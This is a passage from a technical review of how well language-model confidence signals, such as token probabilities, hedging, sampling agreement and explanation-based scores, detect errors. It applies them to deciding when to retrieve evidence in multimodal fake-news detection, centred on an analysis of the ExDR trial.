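Averaging confidence over tokens doesn't guarantee that the score is independent of length. A model may write more on a hard problem and also hesitate more often. Confidence dropped sharply at words such as "Wait" and took about 50 tokens to recover. Wrong MATH500 chains had 6.7 such words per thousand tokens, and right ones had 5.8. Length can also raise the mean, because one doubtful word lowers it less in a longer explanation.

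This audit provides only limited, indirect evidence about sentence-level confidence. DeepConf's token score uses 20 candidates rather than the chosen token, and only 31 MATH500 problems had both right and wrong chains. Comparing chains within each problem also removes differences in difficulty, which a retrieval trigger should detect because it compares different inputs. Sentence-level confidence could be useless for choosing between two explanations of one post and still tend to be lower on harder posts. A test of it as a trigger should check whether it finds errors better than the explanation's length does.

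How well length works depends on the task. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight models on 1,171 problems. The AUROC of length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-answer math problems, but from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, which are closer to classification. Its AUROC also fell by 0.079 to 0.220 on benchmarks other than the one used for development. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong chain was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, but the length distributions overlapped substantially.

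ExDR's explanations are short, so their lengths may vary too little to be much of a signal or to distort one.

### Hedging and stated confidence

Counting hedges such as "maybe" and "perhaps" gave Althoubi an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but this fell to 0.474 once the effect of length was removed, because longer texts contain more hedges. Hedging had an AUROC of 0.56 in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), where models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so about three quarters of the errors had no hedge.

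Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the language model that Apple supplies on its devices for app developers. It has about 3 billion parameters, and developers can't see its token probabilities. The audit compared several signals on free-text answers to TriviaQA questions and GSM8K math problems:

| Signal | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
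| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Response length | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Consistency over five samples | 0.749 | 0.789 |

The model's stated confidence averaged about 99%, so it could hardly distinguish one response from another. The hedge-to-verify ratio comes from *SELFDOUBT* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers. It divides the number of hedging phrases by one plus the number of phrases that signal checking, so a response with four hedges and one check scores 2. After removing the effect of response length, the ratio's AUROC was 0.449 on TriviaQA and 0.502 on GSM8K.

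Response length helped only on math, where harder problems take more steps. On a trivia question, the model either knows the fact or doesn't, and response length barely reflects which. Checking whether a photograph is four years old is probably more like trivia.

Other visible features didn't help much either. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier on 15 of them, including readability and stated confidence, to predict which of the model's confident answers were correct. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.548.

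Repeated sampling was the only signal that worked well on both tasks. On 103 TriviaQA questions, withholding an answer whenever the samples disagreed too much raised accuracy from 42.7% on all questions to 82.8% on the 28.2% still answered. If the system searched instead of withholding, it would search for about 72% of the questions, including nine in ten of those the model got wrong. The model was wrong on about 73% of the questions that would trigger a search, compared with 57% overall.

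### Repeated runs can agree on a wrong label

Sampling agreement did much worse in the classification studies, with an AUROC of about 0.57 when models gave only a label. One likely reason is that classification has fewer possible answers. A model guessing at a trivia question often gives different wrong answers across runs, and this disagreement signals a likely error. With two labels, there is only one wrong answer, so repeated runs reveal an error only if the model sometimes gives the right label.

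Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, even when there are more options. Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options, reasoning raised the match rate from 0.650 to 0.771 for Qwen3-8B. The rate rose in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark. Agreement was still the strongest single signal in the study. A selector trained on six signals, including length, hedging and token probabilities, did no better than agreement on benchmarks outside its training data.

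Lucky guesses also limit every signal on tasks with few labels. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *K* of the inputs and guesses evenly on the rest. If *a* is its accuracy and *c* is the chance that a guess is right, then K = (a − c) / (1 − c). Nothing in the output distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so Althoubi derives a ceiling on the AUROC:

K/a + ½ × (1 − K) × c/a

The first term is the share of correct answers that were not lucky guesses. A perfect signal ranks these answers above every error, but it ranks a lucky guess above an error only half the time.

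For untuned InternVL2.5-8B on AMG, *a* is 0.604 and *c* is 0.5, so *K* is 0.208 and the ceiling is about 0.67. Fine-tuning raises accuracy to 0.845 and the ceiling to about 0.91. The ceiling depends on the strict assumption of even guessing, so a signal could exceed it if some errors come from a recognizable kind of deception that regularly fools the model. Still, an AUROC of 0.65 on a hard two-label task may be close to the best available.

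### Stable explanations

Becker and Soatto proposed a way to use several explanations without reducing each one to a single label. The model writes the explanations before answering. For each one, it estimates the probability that the explanation follows from the question, then gives a probability for each possible answer. The confidence in an answer is its average probability across the explanations, weighted by the probability that each explanation follows from the question.

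Suppose a model writes three explanations for the Madrid post:

| Explanation | Weight | Probability of Fake |
|---|---|---|
| The signs are in Portuguese. | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| The building behind is in Lisbon. | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Protests are common in Madrid. | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The confidence in Fake is (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10) / 1.5 = 0.82. A single run that produced the third explanation would have given Real a probability of 0.90.

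With five explanations per question, the average AUROCs over five multiple-choice datasets were:

| Signal | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.610 | 0.671 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.742 | 0.797 |
| Sampling agreement with reasoning | 0.789 | 0.801 |
| Stable explanations | 0.800 | 0.859 |

Both models are long out of date. The gain over sampling agreement was small for GPT-3.5. Most of the benefit seems to come from averaging the answer probabilities. In a test with GPT-3.5, giving every explanation the same weight produced an average AUROC of 0.805, compared with 0.811 when the explanations were weighted. Keeping the weights but counting only each explanation's final answer gave 0.767.

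Becker and Soatto suspect that the method helps less on short questions that resemble ordinary classification, but the evidence is mixed. On CommonsenseQA, which has the shortest questions, the method did slightly worse than answer-token probability for GPT-3.5 (0.779 against 0.793) but much better for GPT-4 (0.875 against 0.755).

### Whether the explanation supports the label

Another approach, used by ChainUQ, is to check the content of an explanation. A small trained network first estimates confidence from the language model's internal activations, with emphasis on the final conclusion. A calibrator then adjusts the estimate using, among other things, a separate judge model's assessment of whether each reasoning step is sound.

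ChainUQ had AUROCs of 0.759, 0.625, 0.751 and 0.658 on the four datasets where perplexity averaged 0.50. But Yu and colleagues credit this ranking to the first stage, and other trained detectors that read activations came close, the best of them reaching 0.749 on HotpotQA. The comparison therefore shows that activations contain information that perplexity misses, but it provides little evidence about the value of checking the steps.

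The step verdicts matter in the second stage. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Here "rescaling" means isotonic regression, which adjusts the first-stage confidence without looking at the reasoning:

| Dataset | Rescaling alone | With reasoning evidence |
|---|---|---|
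| HotpotQA | 0.157 | 0.049 |
| MuSiQue | 0.224 | 0.159 |
| bAbI | 0.197 | 0.148 |
| StrategyQA | 0.111 | 0.109 |

On HotpotQA, MuSiQue and bAbI, the same judge assessed the steps and decided whether the final answer was right. On StrategyQA, where a program compared the answer with the reference, the reasoning evidence barely helped. Part of the gain may therefore arise because one judge made both assessments. Two larger judges gave the same verdicts in over 91% of cases, which reduces this concern, although different judges can make the same mistakes.

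*Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (Mothilal, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' later answers were consistent with the reasons they gave for labeling a text toxic or harmless. After a model gave its label and reasons, the researchers asked it whether the reasons were enough. For toxic texts, they also asked whether each reason was enough alone. For harmless texts, they removed one reason at a time and asked whether the remaining reasons needed a further one.

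Llama-3.3-70B rated its full list of reasons sufficient in more than 90% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B rated its list sufficient for roughly half of the texts, yet added reasons at least 80% of the time. The 8B model averaged 0.36 on a 0-to-1 scale of whether single reasons suffice, and the 70B model averaged only 0.10. Expecting single reasons to suffice may be too strict a test of coherence, since two weak signs of toxicity can be convincing together. More importantly for deciding when to retrieve evidence, Mothilal and colleagues did not check whether labels were more likely to be wrong when the reasons were inconsistent.

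A similar gap affects the trust scores in Yoo, Zhang and Cao (2025), *Self-Filtered Distillation with LLM-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification*. A large model sorts patents into 637 technical categories and generates explanations for its choices. The trust score averages three numbers: the similarity among three explanations of the same patent, how closely the explanation matches the definition of the chosen category, and a second model's rating of the explanation's plausibility. The score determines how much each example counts in training a smaller model.

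On 1,000 patents, the trust score correlated at 0.685 with the ratings that people with patent examination experience gave the explanations. Keeping only examples with a score above 0.9 raised the smaller model's F1, computed over all label decisions, from 0.821 to 0.960. F1 averaged over categories rose only from 0.401 to 0.404, because strict filtering removed many examples of rare categories.

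These results suggest that the score identifies explanations worth learning from, but Yoo and colleagues don't report how often the large model's label was wrong at each level of trust. An explanation can fit its label well even when the label is wrong. For example, if a model wrongly files an antenna patent under digital communication and then writes only about signal protocols, the explanation will closely match the definition of digital communication.

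## Experiments that change the explanation and measure confidence

Test-set measurements can't show what makes a confidence signal rise or fall. A difficult post may lead to both a long explanation and a low label probability without either affecting the other. An experiment can test whether the explanation affects confidence by keeping the post and the label the same, changing the explanation, and measuring confidence again. Even if confidence changes, the change may not help to find errors, because it could be the same size for right and wrong labels.

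### Replacing the supporting snippets

In the disaster-tweet experiments by dela Cruz and colleagues, the explanation consists of snippets, which are words copied from the tweet that support the label. The model also states its confidence as a number. With everything in one reply, the ECEs were:

| Model | Label only | Snippets first | Label first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.063 |
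| GPT-4o-mini | 0.063 | 0.036 | 0.050 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.075 | 0.065 | 0.056 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.223 | 0.171 | 0.171 |

Snippets lowered the ECE for every model in both orders, but not always by changing the confidence figures. An overconfident model also becomes better calibrated if its accuracy rises and its confidence stays the same. Mistral's accuracy rose by 6.8 points, from 73.3% to 80.1%, while its ECE fell by only 0.052, so its average confidence probably rose slightly. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by only 0.5 points with snippets first, but its ECE fell by 0.033, so its confidence figures must have changed.

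The researchers then tested whether the content of the snippets matters. GPT-4o-mini first gave a label and snippets, and a second prompt showed them to it and asked for a confidence. Before the second prompt, the researchers swapped some of the snippets for others:

| Snippets in the second prompt | ECE, snippets first | ECE, label first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| The model's own | 0.035 | 0.039 |
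| From a related tweet-sorting task | 0.048 | 0.053 |
| Random phrases | 0.074 | 0.059 |

Replacing the snippets with random phrases removed all of the benefit in one order and two thirds in the other, so the model's stated confidence depends on the snippets' content. Dela Cruz and colleagues report that irrelevant snippets significantly lowered confidence, though they give calibration errors rather than average confidence. The swap didn't change the labels, so accuracy couldn't change. If confidence fell and calibration got worse, confidence must have dropped below accuracy for many tweets.

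This is good evidence that the model uses the explanation when it states its confidence. It is weaker evidence that this confidence can signal when to retrieve, because a model that picks a wrong label rarely supports it with random phrases. Suppose a tweet reads "Praying for the rescue teams" and the model labels it as rescue efforts instead of sympathy and support. The model would copy "rescue teams", which is relevant to the wrong label. The study doesn't report an AUROC that would show whether confidence falls in such cases.

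### Varying the amount of reasoning

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, asked Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions at four levels of reasoning, from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work. After each answer, the model gave a confidence between 0 and 1. In this table, mean confidence is the sum of the published accuracy and overconfidence:

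| Reasoning | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The last two columns can't both be right. ECE averages the sizes of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it can't be smaller than the overall gap, yet the table lists an ECE of 0.044 for a model that is overconfident by 0.493. The paper uses the ECE column to argue that a little reasoning makes calibration worse.

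If the overconfidence column is correct, heavy reasoning halved overconfidence, contrary to what the paper's title suggests. The model's stated confidence was near the maximum at every reasoning level, and only its accuracy changed much. This result is uncertain because only 42% of all replies contained a usable answer and confidence, and the confidence number may be missing more often when confidence is low.

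Hiremath and Hiremath explain the drift they expected with a "lock-in" model, in which the language model settles on an answer in its first few words and then writes reasoning that agrees with it. Each consistent sentence raises its confidence without changing whether the answer is correct. The strict form of lock-in predicts that accuracy never improves with more reasoning, but here it rose from 46% to 74%. The researchers accept that real models sometimes change their answers partway through.

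Other experiments suggest that the effect of longer reasoning depends on whether thinking can produce the answer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) varied how many tokens Claude could use for reasoning. Calibration improved where the extra reasoning raised accuracy, but got worse on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, where accuracy had stopped rising. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Its reasoning about a date moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", and the date was still wrong. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) tested tasks with several correct solutions, where longer reasoning found more of the solutions and reduced overconfidence.

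Fake-news detection often resembles the factual questions. Reasoning cannot reveal a photograph's date if the model has never seen the photograph and nothing in it indicates the date. A longer explanation could then raise the model's confidence on the posts that need a search.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, compared extra reasoning with web search on a four-label task. They gave models 300 statements from United Nations climate reports and had them guess how much confidence the reports' experts had assigned to each, from low to very high. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 45.0% right with its best reasoning budget and 88.3% with web search. Larger reasoning budgets led it to choose higher confidence levels than the experts had, with little or no gain in accuracy.

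The "overconfidence" in this study refers to the experts' labels, not the model's certainty in its own answer, so it provides little evidence about when to trigger retrieval. The gain from search is also probably larger than usual, because the reports print the confidence level in brackets after each statement and a search could find the statement with its label attached.

### When the reasoning has already named the answer

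Reasoning before the answer can bias token probabilities. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence, using prompts that ask for reasoning before the answer. They found that if the reasoning includes a phrase such as "therefore the answer should be: C", the probability of "C" in the answer slot is significantly biased. They ran the comparison anyway for GPT-4o and two Llama models. Token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence, with about the same or slightly worse ECE. The study doesn't measure how much of this comes from the bias.

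This happens because each token's probability depends on the text before it. After "The signs look Portuguese, so the pair is", the word "fake" is almost certain, even if the signs are in Spanish.

This would stop a label-level score from triggering retrieval. ExDR's score for the Madrid post was 0.34, low enough to allow a search. If the model had explained first and then given "fake" 0.98 and "real" 0.01, the score would have been 0.99, too high to allow one. ExDR avoids this because its model gives the label before the explanation. A system built on a reasoning model can't avoid it unless it also prompts the model for a label without reasoning.

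Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, measured the size of the effect on MMLU, which has more than 15,000 exam questions in 57 subjects. Seven models answered each question directly and again after reasoning step by step. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option for all seven, and more so when the option was wrong. Some of this could have come from models changing their answers, so the researchers also examined only the questions where both methods gave the same answer. Accuracy was therefore identical for the two methods, but the ECE still rose for all seven models. It went from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

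A designer could fix a uniform rise by moving the threshold. The damage is permanent only if reasoning also scrambles the order of the scores, and *The Cost of Reasoning* tested this on questions about images. Its main measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). If a system refuses its least confident answers first, PRR is the share of a perfect ranking's advantage over random refusal that the signal achieves, so 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, with agreement taken over ten runs:

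| Task | Answer probability, direct | Answer probability, after reasoning | Agreement, direct | Agreement, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.525 | 0.264 |
| General knowledge (OK-VQA) | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.478 |
| University subjects (MMMU-Pro) | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.107 | 0.434 |
| Math (MathVista) | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.345 | 0.684 |

The answer's probability lost 49% to 73% of its ranking power, depending on the task. Agreement between runs improved on three of the four tasks. The paper therefore recommends agreement for models that reason. But agreement also got worse on pet breeds, the only plain classification task, and its PRR fell there for the other three models in the same comparison. For a task like this, the best signal in the table is the label probability without reasoning.

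The same researchers then took 3,900 OK-VQA questions where the reasoning mentioned the final answer, masked every mention in the reasoning, and recomputed the probability of that answer. As a control, they masked the same number of random tokens.

| Text before the answer | PRR of answer probability |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Full reasoning | 0.141 |
| Reasoning with the answer masked | 0.475 |
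| Reasoning with random tokens masked | 0.210 |

Masking the answer restored about 94% of the lost ranking power, while random masking restored 19%. This is the strongest causal evidence on the question because the last three rows have identical answers and therefore identical accuracy. Reasoning length doesn't explain the result, since longer reasoning was associated with lower confidence. Answers that appeared more often in the reasoning also had higher probabilities, even among wrong answers.

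### Suggesting a label to the model

An older method changes the prompt instead of the explanation. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Power of LLM Uncertainty for Active In-Context Example Selection*, asked models to classify a text three times, once with no hint, once with the right label in the prompt, and once with a wrong label. They presented the supplied label as the truth but also instructed the model not to change its answer too easily. They treated a model as certain if its three answers were all right or all wrong, and as uncertain otherwise.

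The method measures how difficult it is to change a model's answer with hints. A model can keep its answer through every hint and still be wrong, which the researchers call "unwaveringly wrong". A rule that retrieves evidence only when this resistance is low would miss all of these errors. Stronger models also changed their answers less, so a rule tuned on one model may not suit another.

The test needs the true label, which a working system doesn't have. With two classes, the system could instead suggest Real in one prompt and Fake in another, and retrieve if the answer changes. PCC similarly has the model argue from each assumption, but it compares the arguments instead of checking whether the label changes.

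Huang and colleagues used the categories to choose worked examples for prompts on sarcasm, humor and financial sentiment, but did not test whether uncertain texts were more often misclassified. With Llama-2, average accuracy was 70.3% using uncertain examples, 69.0% using unwaveringly wrong ones and 68.1% using unwaveringly right ones. These differences are no larger than the reported spreads.

Outside text other than hints also affects confidence. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) changed the context around problems and asked models for a confidence from 0 to 99. The models gave the maximum significantly more often with the changed context than with the baseline context.

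### Training confidence to match the explanation

If a model's confidence doesn't depend on how good its explanation is, training might create the link. CoRA, a method from Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA*, tries this on multiple-choice questions. The model explains, then answers. Its confidence, C, is the probability of the chosen option, rescaled over all the options. A second language model, the judge, scores from 0 to 1 how well the explanation supports the chosen answer, and this score is Q. The judge doesn't see the correct answer. The reward for each reply is

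R = A(1 + λT) − γ(1 − A)C − β max(C − Q, 0)

where A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ, γ and β are weights. T is highest when confidence and support are both high, and falls as they move apart. The second term penalizes confidence in wrong answers, and the third penalizes confidence that the explanation doesn't justify.

Suppose γ and β are both 0.5 and the model gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.95 and a support score of 0.60. The reward is −0.475 − 0.175 = −0.65. With a confidence of 0.60, the reward would be −0.30, so training pushes confidence down.

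The researchers trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 200 questions from each of three datasets, and tested them on 500 more. The datasets were MathQA (math problems), MedQA (medical licensing exam questions) and OpenBookQA (elementary science questions). In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, CoRA had a smaller average gap between C and Q than the untuned model and two other kinds of training. Its effect on calibration was less consistent, with a lower ECE than training on correctness alone in only five of the nine.

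Gemma 2 on MedQA shows how the two results can diverge:

| | Correctness-only training | CoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.6% | 55.6% |
| Support score (Q) | 0.826 | 0.945 |
| Average gap between C and Q | 0.169 | 0.060 |
| ECE | 0.433 | 0.422 |

CoRA closed most of the gap by making the explanations more convincing to the judge, but the model got few more answers right. It was still wrong 44% of the time and still about 98% confident on average. A trigger that skipped retrieval for well-supported answers would therefore have missed most of the errors.

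Xiong and colleagues don't report how well C ranks right answers above wrong ones, but they did train a simple classifier to predict whether an answer was right from surface features of the explanation's wording. Explanations from CoRA gave the highest AUROC in seven of nine cases. The largest gain over correctness-only training was on MathQA with Qwen2.5, from 0.592 to 0.741. On the medical and science questions, CoRA's AUROCs were only 0.503 to 0.627. The explanations became somewhat more informative about errors, mostly in math, but there is no evidence that the confidence score did.

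### Independent evidence or a restatement of the label

An explanation is independent evidence if it adds information about the correct label beyond the model's first guess, and a restatement if it only repeats that guess in more words.

The masking experiment favors restatement. Hiding the answer left the rest of the reasoning in place, so the model could still use any helpful facts in it. Yet the answer's probability ranked errors no better than with no reasoning (0.475 against 0.498). *The Cost of Reasoning* also reports that, on MathVista, the answer's probability rose through the reasoning at almost the same rate for right and wrong answers. One objection is that masking damages the text. On MathVista, masking random tokens made the ranking considerably worse, which suggests that in math the steps themselves carry information.

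The strongest counterargument is that reasoning often improves the answer. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's accuracy on MathVista from 63.6% to 70.4%, which it couldn't have done by only restating an answer. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tracked a small reasoning model's uncertainty about its final answer step by step. The model first wavered between different answers, then its uncertainty dropped abruptly, and from then on its answers were stable and highly accurate. The final probabilities also retain some information about whether the answer is right. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) found lower entropy for right answers than for wrong ones. But in one example from Fu and colleagues, a wrong answer after coherent but mistaken reasoning had a probability of 94%, compared with over 99% after correct reasoning, which leaves very little room for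 a threshold between them.

Both readings can be true because they concern different quantities. Reasoning can be evidence about which label to choose. But once the model has used the reasoning to choose a label, that label's probability mostly reflects the conclusion of the reasoning, so a system that treats the explanation and the probability as two signals counts the same information twice. A label probability measured before the reasoning doesn't have this problem.

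ExDR measures its label probability at the right moment, but its third signal comes from an explanation written to fit a label already chosen. None of these experiments edits such an explanation and measures its token probabilities. The closest test is still Becker and Soatto's, in which token probabilities barely distinguished explanations of right answers from those of wrong ones. For this kind of explanation, the evidence better supports restatement.

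## The ExDR trial on multimodal fake news

Ding and colleagues tested ExDR's three signals with retrieval switched on, so their trial shows both whether the trigger picks posts the model got wrong and whether retrieval then improves the labels.

### Datasets, models and thresholds

The main dataset is AMG, which contains 3,018 real and 2,004 fake posts. *Each Fake News is Fake in its Own Way* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how they were collected. The fakes are posts from Instagram, Facebook and Twitter that fact-checking sites had debunked. The same sites supplied only 126 verified true posts, so most of the real ones come from the accounts of news outlets such as Reuters. Experts sorted the fakes by type of deception. In 475 of them, an old picture illustrates a supposedly recent event, as in the flooded station example.

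With this makeup, a system that always answers "Real" is right about 60% of the time. A model may also learn to tell news outlets from ordinary users by their style, without checking any facts.

ExDR retrieves from the same training posts used to fine-tune its models. Another 517 posts are for choosing thresholds, and 973 are for testing. The second test uses 3,295 English posts from MR², a rumor dataset, but keeps the retrieval store and fine-tuned models from AMG.

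Ding and colleagues tested five models that read images and text: Qwen2.5-VL with 7 and 32 billion parameters, InternVL2.5 with 8 and 26 billion, and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral with 7 billion. They tested each one before and after fine-tuning with LoRA.

When the trigger fires, ExDR compares the model's explanation with the stored explanations and guesses the type of deception by majority vote among the closest matches. It then retrieves the most similar stored post of that type and the most similar one with the opposite label to the model's. A simpler version retrieves only one post.

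To set the three thresholds, the researchers tried 100 random combinations and then searched around the best five. For untuned LLaVA, this method gave 75.9% accuracy on AMG, compared with 68.4% for a grid of evenly spaced values and 67.8% for Bayesian search, which uses earlier results to choose what to try next. For untuned InternVL 8B, it gave 68.8%, lower than the grid's 70.5% and Bayesian search's 71.0%. Accuracy can therefore depend as much on the choice of thresholds as on the choice of signals.

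### Three rival triggers

FL-RAG originally retrieved each time the model had generated a fixed number of tokens. Ding and colleagues' version retrieves when the input is longer than a set length, so it does not use the model's confidence.

*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE. The method drafts the next sentence and, if any token in the draft has a probability below a threshold, retrieves evidence and rewrites the sentence.

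*DRAGIN* (Su, Tang and colleagues, 2024) scores each generated token and retrieves if any score is above a threshold. The score is the token's entropy multiplied by the highest attention it receives from any later token. Common words such as "the" score zero.

Jiang and colleagues designed FLARE for long texts that may need several searches, so it has little chance to benefit from repeated searches in a one-sentence reply about a single post. Its rule also depends on the least probable token in the reply, so unusual wording in the explanation can trigger a search even when the label is certain.

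### What the two metrics measure

Ding and colleagues introduce two metrics. Retrieval Identification (RI) is the share of triggered posts that the model had labeled wrongly before retrieval. Retrieval Efficiency (RE) compares the accuracy gained with the number of retrievals:

RE = (share of full retrieval's gain achieved) / (share of posts retrieved)

"Full retrieval" means retrieving evidence for every post. Suppose full retrieval raises accuracy by 10 points, and a trigger raises it by 6 points by retrieving for 40% of posts. The trigger achieves 60% of the gain with 40% of the retrievals, so RE is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5.

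A random trigger is a natural baseline for both metrics. Its RI equals the base error rate on average, and its RE is about 1 because retrieving for a random 20% of posts should yield about 20% of the full gain. Retrieving for every post gives an RI of exactly the base error rate and an RE of exactly 1. Ding and colleagues compare RI between triggers but not with the base error rate.

RI ignores the errors that a trigger misses. A trigger that fires once in 973 posts and happens to pick an error scores 100%.

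RE is hard to interpret when full retrieval barely changes accuracy or lowers it. For fine-tuned InternVL 8B on MR², ExDR has an RE of 51.91, largely because full retrieval gained only 0.2 points while the trigger gained 1.4. For untuned InternVL 26B on MR², ExDR has the highest RE in its group, 8.07, even though the trigger lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 65.7%. Full retrieval lowered it to 65.4%, and dividing one loss by the other gives a positive score that looks like a success. Ding and colleagues mark some such cases with a plus or minus sign but leave this one unmarked.

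### Error detection without fine-tuning

These are the RI scores on AMG for untuned models, in percent, with the base error rate added:

| Model | Base error rate | FL-RAG | FLARE | DRAGIN | ExDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 36.5 | 41.5 | 38.3 | 36.1 | 38.8 |
| InternVL 8B | 39.6 | 41.6 | 39.4 | 39.5 | 43.8 |
| LLaVA 7B | 40.9 | 47.8 | 49.9 | 49.7 | 64.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 31.0 | 38.9 | 30.8 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
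| InternVL 26B | 33.2 | 50.5 | 32.6 | 29.8 | 37.0 |

ExDR did much better than chance at picking posts that LLaVA had misclassified, and slightly better than chance for InternVL 8B and Qwen 7B. For Qwen 32B, the posts it picked were misclassified slightly less often than average. For InternVL 26B, it retrieved evidence for only about 105 posts, so its 3.8-point lead over chance amounts to about four more misclassified posts and could easily be luck.

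Input length had a higher RI than ExDR for three of the five models. This contradicts Ding and colleagues' conclusion that ExDR consistently outperforms the other triggers. Length may have scored higher because news outlets and ordinary users write posts of different lengths, so a post's length partly indicates its source.

FLARE and DRAGIN stayed close to the base error rate except on LLaVA. Their RE scores for InternVL 8B were 1.01 and 1.00, about what they would get by retrieving for nearly every post or choosing posts at random.

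The published trigger rates make it possible to estimate how many errors ExDR found. Multiplying the trigger rate by RI gives the share of all posts that were both triggered and wrong, and dividing by the base error rate gives the share of errors found:

| Untuned model, AMG | Posts triggered | Errors found (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 67.4% | 72% |
| InternVL 8B | 59.2% | 65% |
| LLaVA 7B | 27.2% | 43% |
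| Qwen 32B | 54.6% | 53% |
| InternVL 26B | 10.8% | 12% |

If a trigger selected posts at random, the share of errors it caught would equal the share of posts it selected. ExDR beat this baseline by 16 percentage points for LLaVA but by no more than 6 for any other model.

The pattern on MR² was similar. RI was 57.6% for LLaVA against a base error rate of 46.2%. For the two Qwen models and InternVL 8B, it was only 0.7 to 1.6 points above the base rate, and for InternVL 26B it was 3.5 points below.

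### High precision but few retrievals after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning cut the models' base error rates on AMG to between 14.0% and 15.8%, and ExDR's RI rose to between 50.0% and 66.7%. The models therefore misclassified the posts that triggered retrieval at least three times as often as posts overall. The other methods' RI never exceeded 18.6%, and in six of fifteen cases they never triggered retrieval. These results are the trial's strongest evidence that ExDR's signals carry information about errors.

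The trigger rates for fine-tuned models can be estimated by turning the RE formula around:

share of posts retrieved = (share of full retrieval's gain achieved) / RE

For untuned Qwen 7B, retrieving one example for every input raised accuracy from 63.5% to 70.4%. Retrieving only when triggered raised it to 69.6%, which is 0.88 of that gain (6.1 / 6.9). Dividing 0.88 by the trigger's RE of 1.32 gives a trigger rate of 67%, which matches the published 67.4%. The same calculation gives 58% for InternVL 8B and 27% for LLaVA, against published rates of 59.2% and 27.2%.

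For the fine-tuned models it gives the following rough figures, adjusted to whole numbers of posts that fit the RI scores:

| Fine-tuned model, AMG | RI | Posts triggered, of 973 | Errors among them | All errors | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 50.0% | about 42 | 21 | 154 | 14% |
| InternVL 8B | 60.0% | about 25 | 15 | 151 | 10% |
| LLaVA 7B | 66.7% | about 6 | 4 | 137 | 3% |
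| InternVL 26B | 58.5% | about 41 | 24 | 143 | 17% |

These estimates use rounded accuracies, and small rounding errors matter when the gains are below one point. The published table also seems to contain mistakes. F1 is higher than accuracy for full retrieval with fine-tuned LLaVA and Qwen 32B, but in no other fine-tuned result on AMG, so the two figures may be swapped. If they are, the estimate rises from 6 posts to 9 for LLaVA and from 22 to 56 for Qwen 32B. Because the Qwen 32B estimate is so uncertain, this report's table omits that model.

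Even allowing for these uncertainties, ExDR detected only a small share of the fine-tuned models' errors. For LLaVA, it did not trigger a search for more than 130 items that the model had labeled wrongly.

High RI is also easier to reach when a trigger fires rarely, because it can pick only the most doubtful posts. Assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread, as in the earlier estimate for label scores, the figures in the table correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.73 to 0.78, about as good as the best label probabilities in Cook and Song's experiments. A single label score set to pick the 40 most doubtful posts might therefore have done as well as ExDR's combination. Ding and colleagues didn't compare the triggers at equal retrieval rates, so the trial doesn't show whether it would have. For the untuned models, the AUROC is about 0.71 for LLaVA and between 0.48 and 0.58 for the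 rest.

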